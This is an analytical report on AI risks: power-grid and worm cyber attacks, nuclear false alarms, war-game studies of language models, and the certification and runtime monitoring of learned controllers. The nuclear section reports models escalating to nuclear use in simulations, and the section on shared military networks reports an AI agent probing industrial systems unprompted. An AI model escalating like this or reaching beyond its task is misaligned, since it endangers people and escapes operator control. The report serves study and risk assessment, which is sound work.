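AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs costly precautions. GovAI argues that power grid attacks causing $100 billion in damage are a poor basis for such a threshold. An AI system that enabled low-skilled attackers to carry one out would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so other thresholds should already have triggered precautions. The most capable states may be able to mount such an attack without AI.

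GovAI considers $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier than larger ones and therefore more useful for setting thresholds. An attacker could concentrate on one region and would need to coordinate fewer sites. At $143 per person-day without power, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, such as ten million people without power for a week. At the same rate, the 2003 blackout would have cost about $7 billion if its 50 million victims had been without power for a day on average.

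Even the lower threshold is hard to reach. An outage affecting one million customers, as in the level 4 case, would cut power to about 2.5 million people and cause losses of roughly $360 million a day. Losses would reach $2 billion in six days but would take four weeks to reach $10 billion. Such an outage would be more than 1,000 times as disruptive as the one in Ukraine, if each Ukrainian customer counts as one person.

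Batteries International reports much larger losses from a model of an attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid. The security company Centrii estimated damage of $12 billion to $65 billion, with 30 million people potentially affected. At $143 per person per day, losses of that size would require all 30 million people to lose power for 3 to 15 days. Centrii earns money by assessing such risks. The long outage is the assumption that most needs independent checking, because utilities often restore power quickly when equipment has only been disconnected.

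### Worms that destroy data

Halstead and Righetti estimate that two 2017 worms, NotPetya and WannaCry, cost about $10 billion and $1 billion respectively. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion.

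Halstead and Righetti argue that most attackers lack only an "elite exploit", their term for code that can take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The events of 2017 support this view. Someone published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and attackers used them in both worms within two months. Grid attacks require a much broader range of skills, so a sudden improvement in one AI ability could raise the risk from worms faster than the risk from grid attacks.

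In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated how much damage would result if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. They assumed an open-weight model with no safeguards.

| Estimate | Effect of this AI ability |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Roughly triples |
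| Expected annual damage from all such worms | Rises two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |
| Expected annual damage from the first major worm, from a separate risk model | Rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |

Halstead and Righetti's risk model combines how many people could launch a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50,000 individual professional hackers and AI gives a quarter of them an elite exploit. If each of those hackers had a one in 100,000 chance per year of launching a worm that did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $1.25 billion a year. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would be $12.5 billion. Nobody can measure willingness precisely enough to choose between these figures.

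Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, which ended in January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach this ability in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti say that both dates now look conservative because Claude Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. They did not think AI had met their condition by July, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong safeguards. An open-weight model with similar abilities might meet it.

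The estimates also exclude physical damage to equipment. A worm that targets data could still endanger people, for example by wiping hospital computers or stopping a port.

### Which inputs are measured

The later steps in a damage model generally have better evidence than the earlier ones.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Number of people a regional grid serves | Measured |
| Size and duration of past outages | Measured, though cyber attacks have caused only small ones |
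| Cost of a day without power | Estimated from past outages and from what people say they would pay to avoid one; less certain for outages lasting weeks |
| Repair time after damage at many sites | Mostly expert judgement |
| Number of sites an attacker could disable together | Expert judgement |
| Number of capable attackers, and their willingness to attack | Expert judgement, with wide disagreement |
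| What AI adds | Measured on simulated networks; expert judgement for real attacks |

Therefore, 700 million person-days at $143 each, or about $100 billion, is a reasonable estimate of what a blackout would cost if it happened. It doesn't measure how likely the blackout is.

### Could attackers outpace repairs?

Over three decades, cyber attacks rarely had lasting military effects, but *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will change this. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, its cyber attacks on communications and energy did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper also cites a theory that attackers must trade off speed, intensity and control. An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn how the equipment works and is more likely to make mistakes.

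One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, compared AI cyber attacks to earthquakes, saying they will be large and hard to stop entirely, but societies can probably recover if they prepare. Another participant said that cyber attacks involving AI already cost more than $20 billion a year worldwide, the survey's threshold for catastrophic harm. If so, many small attacks over a year can cost more than one large attack, though hospitals and power companies would find the small ones easier to manage.

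Bahrami and colleagues reply that past attacks were weak because they relied on people, who could study only so many targets and run only so many operations at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) likewise argues that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of a simulated company network for $168 supports this argument, though nobody was defending that network.

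Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers disable five substations a day and crews can restore ten, the crews keep up. If AI lets the attackers disable 15 a day, the number out of service grows by five a day, even though each repair is as quick as before. Damage that engineers can reverse would then last as long as the attackers could continue.

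However, crews can disconnect equipment from the network and run it by hand, as they did in Ukraine, which cuts off the attackers however fast their software works. The argument about speed is stronger for attacks that destroy equipment, because recovery then depends on how quickly factories can supply replacements. No recorded attack has stayed ahead of repairs for weeks, but nearly all of them came before the AI models that could remove the labour limit.

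US regulators may also have underestimated the risk of coordinated attacks on the power grid. In 2019 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that regulators had not analysed a coordinated attack on dispersed targets when they decided which grid companies must meet the full cybersecurity standards. An attacker could target many sites that are each too small to fall under the full standards but are very important together.

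### Whom retaliation restrains

The states most able to black out a large part of the United States also have the most to lose from a war with it. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and Cyber Command, told Axios (*The Big One*) that the United States might not limit its response to cyberspace. GovAI concludes that, outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain such states significantly. AI that made such an attack easier for them might therefore add little risk in peacetime.

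China's behaviour is consistent with this. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports strong evidence that Chinese hackers have gained access to US energy systems, but they have not caused outages. They may be keeping the access for a future war, when the threat of retaliation would deter them less.

Halstead and Righetti place Iran, which is already at war with the United States, at level 4. US officials suspect that Iran carried out the July attacks on water systems, which caused no regional disaster. If they are right, this is some evidence that a level 4 state cannot easily cause mass disruption even when it is at war, though Iran may also have held back.

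Deterrence works less well against people who expect to remain anonymous or have little to lose. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that terrorist groups and individuals may become capable of large attacks. Halstead and Righetti count about five states operating at level 5 and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If AI gave even 1% of those hackers a dangerous ability, there would be 100 to 1,000 new potential attackers. Individuals regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems between 1998 and 2005, before security improved.

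That precedent applies better to worms than to attacks on the power grid, because one person can release a worm, but a week-long blackout would still require many successful attacks and knowledge of the equipment. GovAI replies that an AI able to supply all of this to an amateur would have more harmful uses.

The threat of retaliation also cannot deter an accident. Nakasone raised the possibility of a state with hidden access to food or water systems causing an outage by losing control of its own AI agent. The victim might not know that the damage was unintended.

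### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Attackers benefit from the delay between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and then target anyone who has not installed it. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. Both authors work at Bridgewater, an investment firm that tracks cyber incidents to manage its portfolio. At that pace, an industrial plant that needs several weeks to plan a shutdown would typically install the fix after attackers had begun exploiting the flaw.

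Leading AI companies have given selected organisations early access to their strongest models so that defenders can find flaws first. Attar and Habib see this head start as temporary because capable open-weight models are now available. They add that defenders have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

That asymmetry applies to a single break-in. In a coordinated attack on 50 power sites, the attacker has to avoid detection at every site, because defenders who catch the intruder at one may be able to protect the others if they share the warning quickly. The companies in the Lloyd's scenario failed to do so. AI that monitors networks could therefore help more against the largest attacks than against small ones.

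Counts of extortion attacks do not yet show a sharp change in growth. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which summarises a Financial Times analysis, reports that the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 such incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 10,000, a rise of 41% from 2025, compared with an average rise of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. None of the incidents Orange analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. Attar and Habib, by contrast, report exponential growth in incidents and in the share linked to AI, but growing interest in AI could make people more likely to identify its role.

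For now, the balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on the equipment. A large software company can use AI to find a flaw in its own product and send out a fix within hours, but the owner of a 15-year-old industrial controller may never receive one. AI is therefore likely to favour defenders of well-maintained software before it favours defenders of operational technology (OT).

The rush to fix flaws can also cause damage. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that most of the disruptions in November 2026 appear to have come from efforts to secure systems rather than from attacks. The disruptions included an outage at Microsoft and a halt to US air travel. Installing fixes more slowly would allow more testing but also give attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

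### Warnings of infrastructure collapse

VandeHei and Allen interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive attacks on companies and infrastructure over the next 18 months. Their agreement is notable because they included both enthusiasts and critics of AI. But they may have relied on the same information, and the frequent disruption they predicted is much less severe than a national collapse.

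Some warnings go further. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, told Tom's Guide that AI attacks on power, water, banking or the internet were plausible within a year and advised people to prepare for two weeks of disruption. According to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. CSIS imagines a 2030 attack that stops electricity, payments, flights and phones at the same time.

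Other specialists expect serious but more limited harm. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that a major attack would probably hit a few targets or one industry, because attackers would not use their best tools on everything at once. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, summarising VandeHei and Allen's article, adds that the United States has thousands of utilities and no single switch that shuts down the grid, so even a successful attack would probably stay regional. Robert Lee, chief executive of Dragos, thinks the threat is less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most realise, and argues that theoretical catastrophes distract from the attacks already under way.

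In one of the few numerical forecasts, Attar and Habib say Bridgewater is managing money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. They do not say how much damage would count as destabilising, so it may be hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was right. Lloyd's one-in-200 benchmark concerns a specific and probably much larger disaster, which could explain much of the difference between the two probabilities.

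One year without such an attack would be only weak evidence against an annual risk of one in three, because at that risk two out of three years would pass without one. Five such years in a row would be stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be only about 13%. But AI will have changed so much in five years that the result would be of little use for estimating the risk by then.

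## Nuclear false alarms and simulated crises

In November 1979 and June 1980, US computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks, and in September 1983 a Soviet computer falsely reported an American one. Each time, people on duty worked out that the alarm was false before anyone launched a weapon. AI could make such errors easier or harder to catch. The most direct evidence comes from war games in which language models lead or advise nuclear powers. How often the models use nuclear weapons ranges from almost never to nearly always, depending largely on the game's design.

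### Why nuclear command has the greatest destructive potential

A single mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people, because one order can fire hundreds of missiles and nobody can call them back.

Nuclear command also has no safe state to fall back on, whereas a refinery can shut down. Nuclear planners can reduce the risk of launching on a false alarm by waiting, but waiting increases the risk that a real attack would destroy their leaders and missiles before they could respond.

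According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), US satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a missile attack, but another system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast. The president had about three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

AI could enter this system at several points. A learned model could classify satellite and radar signals as missiles or harmless events. A language model could summarise the reports for commanders and draft their options. AI could also compile or translate messages between warning centres, leaders and forces.

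### What the machines reported and what people checked

The table draws on the National Security Archive, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* and Physics Today, and its timings come from the sources named below.

| Date | Computer report | What people checked | Time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Massive Soviet attack | Satellites and radars, which showed no launches | About six minutes | Software simulating an attack got into the live display |
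| 3 June 1980 | 2, then 200 missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars, which showed no launches | False reports lasted about 30 minutes | A failed 46-cent chip |
| 26 September 1983 | One US missile, then four more | Whether such a small attack made sense | Under five minutes to decide, 23 to be sure | Sunlight reflecting off clouds |

In 1979 a false attack appeared simultaneously at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, and at other US command centres. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. Missile crews went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after six minutes satellites had still not confirmed an attack, and leaders decided against retaliation.

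Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, reportedly received a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He was within a minute of phoning the president when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, tells it in a memoir. The National Security Archive links these calls to the 1979 alarm, but they may belong to the alarm of 3 June 1980, which the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) places in the early morning.

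The 1980 alarms originated in the equipment that sent messages, not in the sensors. NORAD's computer routinely reported "000" missiles, and a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Engineers then changed the program to detect the error if it recurred. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that the change did not immediately identify the same error on 6 June, when some bomber crews started their engines again.

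In the Soviet case, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had orders to pass warnings up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. Tensions were high, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reports that Petrov took less than five minutes to judge the alarm false, and that he was partly guessing. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites. Business Insider reports that he waited 23 minutes for confirmation.

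Petrov's reasoning would not have helped in 1979, when the screens showed a large and realistic attack. In both American cases, officers recognised the false alarm by checking evidence that did not depend on the faulty computer. If an AI model merged all the sensor readings into one assessment, officers could lose that check unless they could still see the original readings. But a model might detect within seconds that two command centres were displaying different numbers, as they were in June 1980.

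### How reassuring the record is

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts but said "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who was less confident, argued that the same alarms could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also argued that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the design of the command system was at fault too.

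There have been too few serious alarms to settle the argument. The Harvard Crimson counted 3,703 routine conferences about missile displays between January 1979 and June 1980, 148 about possible attacks, and five to assess more serious threats. Five serious alarms without a disaster show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of disaster per alarm is below about 45%.

These counts also suggest how accurate an AI model would need to be. A model that judged the roughly 100 possible attacks a year and correctly dismissed 99.9% of the harmless ones would still report a false attack about once a decade. If the chance of a real attack were one in 1,000 per year, its false reports would outnumber real ones by 100 to one. Its developers would also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train it on missile tests and simulations, and NORAD mistook a simulation for a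 real attack in 1979.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulated crises among eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model in any given game. On each of 14 turns, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each model played ten games in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. When the game began peacefully, GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, or about once per game. A version of GPT-4 without safety training averaged about 20 nuclear actions per game and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." All five models are now obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that safety training makes a large difference.

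Only one of these studies compared models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play a game about a fictional clash between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. It had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models were not closer to human behaviour on this measure.

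The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. That is a serious weakness in a tool for predicting how a particular foreign leader would react.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 steps that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of games, at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. Claude crossed it in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession.

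All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

Two studies from August 2026 tested models on single decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Four recommended a launch in at least 83% of answers, whatever the situation or language.

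### Why the results differ so much

Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, which makes the effect of their designs easier to see.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Design | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 12 to 20 turns | All games |
| Touchent, in English | One choice; launching guarantees victory and the opponent cannot retaliate | All answers |

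Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than individual decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions would do so at least once in about 28% of games that long. The top two rows therefore need not reflect any difference in behaviour, but the counting method cannot explain the bottom two.

Scoring explains more. In Payne's game, the side that picks the higher step gains territory, and a large enough lead ends the game. Civilian deaths don't affect the score. A player that makes a concession while its opponent attacks loses territory, so it is not surprising that no model made one. Touchent went further and deliberately set the rules so that launching always won.

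Payne's count may also exaggerate nuclear use because it includes every step on the ladder above the threshold for tactical use, and two of those steps are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. The small sample matters less, since a result of 95% in 21 games still implies a true rate above about 76% for this game.

Prompt wording also affects models' choices. Payne told players in one scenario that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Such wording could explain some of the change in GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines, because the scenarios with deadlines also described different crises from those without. Jensen and colleagues better isolated the effect of wording by adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and the option of a nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear threats and attacks by up to 8 percentage points, but had no significant effect on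 most models.

Less obvious changes to the prompt can have larger effects. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a game it was already winning, launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English, 37% when told to reason in Japanese, and 40% when given neither instruction. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear threats or attacks in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

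Models can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the options. On 24% of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked only once would not know that the model might answer differently the next time.

No one's life depended on the models' answers in these experiments. Several models refused to discuss a nuclear strike until Touchent presented it as a move in a board game, so the game framing may make them more willing to launch. Human players in war games also know that nobody will die, so the experts in the study by Lamparth and colleagues are a fair comparison. But none of the nuclear experiments had human players, and people might also escalate in Payne's game if given the same rules and briefings.

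The experiments also differ greatly from any system a government is known to use. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that these could change a model's behaviour. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what would happen in a real crisis. The experiments are more useful as evidence that small changes in the question can change the advice, because a frightened official might well describe the situation as a threat to national survival and demand an answer within minutes.

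### When a cyber intrusion looks like preparation for a strike

Suppose a country's conventional and nuclear missile units share a communications network, and a rival breaks in to locate the conventional units. The defenders discover the intruder but cannot tell what it wants, because access that lets someone read messages may also let them block launch orders. An enemy would want to block those orders just before a nuclear attack, so the defenders might move their missiles or put them on alert. The rival's satellites would detect the change.

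Journalists raised a similar possibility after the 1980 alarms, asking whether Soviet officers might respond to the American alert with their own. A US defence official would not rule out such a "chain reaction", according to the National Security Archive. The threat of retaliation may deter attacks on power grids, but in a nuclear false alarm it adds to the danger, because the victim could retaliate for an attack that nobody had planned.

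AI agents could make such a misunderstanding more likely. At Monterrey, Claude looked for industrial systems unprompted. An agent exploring a conventional military network might similarly enter a part that serves nuclear forces, without its operators intending or noticing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), which summarises a meeting of about 50 experts, warns that even short periods of autonomous action could speed up cyber operations and create problems of control, escalation and attribution.

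The war games have not tested this danger, which follows from how shared networks work. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons about as often when the game began with a cyber attack as when it began peacefully. But the players knew who had attacked whom, so they had little to misread.

### What promises of human control leave out

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

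A president could keep a promise that a human will make the final decision while relying on an AI model to identify the missiles, summarise the evidence and list the options. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to follow such advice with little thought, which would leave the model making the decision in practice. A president with three to seven minutes to decide would have little chance to question the advice. Countries would also find it hard to verify what software a rival uses in its command centres.

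A system under "human control" may also give people very little control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if an attack had killed its leaders. If the system lost contact with them and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could start a largely automatic retaliation. The officers would have taken the last step, but with almost no way to check whether the system's readings were correct.

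After the false alarms of June 1980, US military leaders ordered forces not to move in response to computer-generated warnings until someone had confirmed the threat, according to a declassified history published by the National Security Archive. A similar rule for AI could require confirmation from at least one sensor whose readings reach officers without passing through an AI model.

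## Testing and certifying AI inside safety-critical equipment

Unlike nuclear command, most civilian equipment has a safe state. A pump can stop, and a car can usually pull over. Engineers can therefore use a learned component they don't fully trust, if they limit what it can do and back it up with simpler equipment they can test thoroughly. They understand these methods fairly well, but several of the standards for applying them to AI are unfinished, and the European Union has postponed its rules for AI in critical infrastructure until December 2027.

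### From operating limits to withdrawal

Suppose a waterworks wants a learned controller to set its chlorine dose. The engineers first define the operating limits, meaning the conditions in which the controller may run. The plant must be able to measure each condition. It can check whether the river water's cloudiness and temperature are within the range of the training data, but "unusual river water" is too vague to measure. If either is outside its range, a conventional controller takes over.

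The engineers then analyse the hazards. Too much chlorine can make people ill, and too little lets germs through. Switching off the dosing pump prevents an overdose but sends untreated water to the town, so it is not a safe response to every fault. Closing the valve to the town is better, because the town can use stored water for a few hours. The analysis also has to cover cases in which nothing breaks, such as a dose that matches the sensor reading when the reading is wrong.

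Next, the owner and the regulator agree on a tolerable failure rate, say one dangerous overdose in 5,000 years. A separate protection system will close the valve if chlorine gets too high. If the learned controller makes a dangerous error once every ten years, the protection system will have to act 500 times in 5,000 years, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands.

Safety integrity levels (SILs) turn such targets into standard categories. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, gives these ranges:

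| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems needed no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

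A limit of one failure in 500 demands falls in SIL 2, but it is enough only if the controller makes no more than one dangerous error in ten years. By the rule of three, showing that would take 30 years without an error. If the engineers assume one error a year instead, they need only three error-free years, but the protection system may then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which is SIL 3. This is usually the better choice, because engineers know how to build a SIL 3 shutdown system but not how to prove that a learned controller errs only once a decade.

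The next step is to check the data and the model. A research project for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, concentrated on three properties: whether the data represent the conditions of use, whether the model performs well on data it has not seen, and whether it withstands small disturbances. A large dataset can still contain few examples of an important condition. Three years of readings taken every five minutes make about 315,000 records but include only three spring thaws. The engineers could train the model on two thaws and test it on the third, which is a harder test than a random sample of readings, but passing it would still be only one success.

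For simulation, CISA advises owners to start with simple, fast models and then move on to realistic test systems that include the physical controllers. Engineers can simulate a stuck sensor, a late reading or a flood without endangering anyone.

The learned controller then runs at the real plant in what is often called shadow mode, receiving live readings and proposing doses while the conventional controller runs the pump. Three plants could collect the three years of evidence in one year. However, shadow mode hides some errors because the conventional controller keeps the water close to its target, so the learned controller never has to recover from its own mistakes. If it proposes a slightly high dose every five minutes, the proposals do no harm, but the excess could build up in a real tank if those doses were delivered.

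Staged deployment might begin at one plant, with a narrow range of permitted doses and an operator on duty. If a fault shows up once every 100 days at an average plant, a 30-day trial will miss it 74% of the time at one plant but only 5% of the time at ten. But if the trial is in July, adding plants will not reveal a fault that appears only during the thaw.

CISA recommends recording the controller's inputs and outputs while it is in use, and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. The owner should set these thresholds before deployment, because people under pressure find reasons to carry on, as managers at Uber did. For example, the waterworks might withdraw the controller if the protection system has to act three times in a year. If the controller's true rate were one error a year, it would reach this threshold in only about 8% of years.

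Withdrawing an AI system also requires another way to run the equipment. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output with other sensors or their own senses, and negotiating contracts that let the owner switch AI features off. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, so owners should find out what happens when the connection fails.

### What a safety case contains

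A safety case brings this evidence together. It has a main claim, supporting claims, evidence for each, and the assumptions that connect them. For the chlorine controller, the main claim would be that dangerous overdoses reach the town no more than once in 5,000 years. Part of the case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The protection system fails at most once in 5,000 demands | Failure records of its parts; regular shutdown tests | It shares a chlorine sensor with the controller |
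| The controller makes at most one dangerous error a year | Three plant-years in shadow mode | River conditions that did not occur in that time |
| The plant detects when it leaves the operating limits | Tests on recorded floods and thaws | A change that no sensor measures |
| Staff can run the plant by hand | Timed drills | Experienced staff leave, or drills stop |

The last column is the easiest to neglect. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that a recent safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the work largely as paperwork. A safety case is more useful if someone independent tries to prove it wrong.

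### Why standards for conventional software fit badly

Regulators have long experience of judging conventional software. DO-178C, the main standard for software on aircraft, assigns software a level from A to E according to how bad the consequences of a failure would be. Developers must provide more evidence for software whose failure would be worse, but the standard doesn't use failure rates.

Much of that evidence concerns traceability. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. Developers can tell an inspector why a line of ordinary code is there, but nobody can usefully explain the purpose of a single parameter in a neural network that has a million of them.

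Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. At level A, tests must run every line of code and show that each condition in a decision can change the result. If no test has run a line, engineers know they have missed a situation. But a neural network performs mostly the same multiplications for every input, so a few photographs taken in sunshine could run nearly all of its code without testing how it performs in fog.

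IEC 61508 has similar problems, since it also relies on engineers working from written requirements. Its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in systems at SIL 2 and above.

Under these standards, engineers usually follow a V-shaped process. They work down from requirements to detailed design, then back up through tests of each part and of the whole system. EASA has proposed a W-shaped process for machine learning, which adds checks in the middle on the data, the training and the trained model before engineers build the model into the product. The V-shaped process lacks these needed checks, but adding them can't provide a complete specification where none exists.

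### What formal verification proved about ACAS Xu

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input within a stated range, which testing cannot do. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes.

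The networks are simple enough to analyse. Their inputs are physical quantities, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and they choose one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has 300 units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once a verifier fixes which units output zero, the calculation is linear, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks a given rule. But there are 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, far too many to try one by one.

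Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced *Reluplex*, a method that rules out large groups of combinations at once. They used it to check ten properties. One was that the network always advises a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds. They proved this for 42 networks. They found inputs that violated some of the other properties, and some checks ran out of time.

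None of these proofs shows that two aircraft will avoid a collision, because that depends on a series of advice and on how both aircraft move in response. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran examined complete encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and another aircraft that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found that some encounters ended in a collision. Their result applies to the early networks, not to every version of ACAS Xu.

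This kind of verification suits small controllers whose inputs have a clear physical meaning. Engineers at the waterworks could try to prove that their controller never raises the dose when chlorine is already high. They could not do the same for a vision system that detects pedestrians, because there is no written specification to check it against. Modern vision and language models also have far more than 300 units. Research on verifying larger networks continues, but the National Academies list scaling these methods among the main gaps.

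### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance avoids having to prove anything about the learned controller, because engineers verify the much simpler equipment around it. At the waterworks, it would work as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a dose.
2. A simple monitor reads the chlorine level from its own sensor.
3. If the level is below a switching threshold, the pump follows the learned controller.
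4. If the level reaches the threshold, the monitor hands the pump to a conventional backup controller.
5. The learned controller gets the pump back only when the level is well below the threshold and an operator agrees.

The difficult part is choosing the threshold. The monitor must switch early enough that

monitor delay + recovery time < time left before the safe limit.

Suppose the safe limit is 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and the level is normally 2. With the pump stuck at full speed, the level can rise by 0.1 a minute. The monitor needs up to four minutes to take a reading and switch, and chlorine already in the pipes can keep the level rising for another six. The level can therefore rise by 1 in the ten minutes after it crosses the monitor's threshold, so the threshold can be no higher than 3. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2, the engineers should set the threshold at 2.8.

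The figure of 0.1 a minute comes from the size of the pump, not from anything the controller has learned, so the calculation still holds if the river changes or someone retrains the model. But it does depend on the sensor's delay. If dirt lengthens that delay from four minutes to ten, the threshold falls to 2.2, and ordinary variation will often trigger the backup. At 12 minutes, the threshold equals the normal level, and the plant can't use the learned controller at all.

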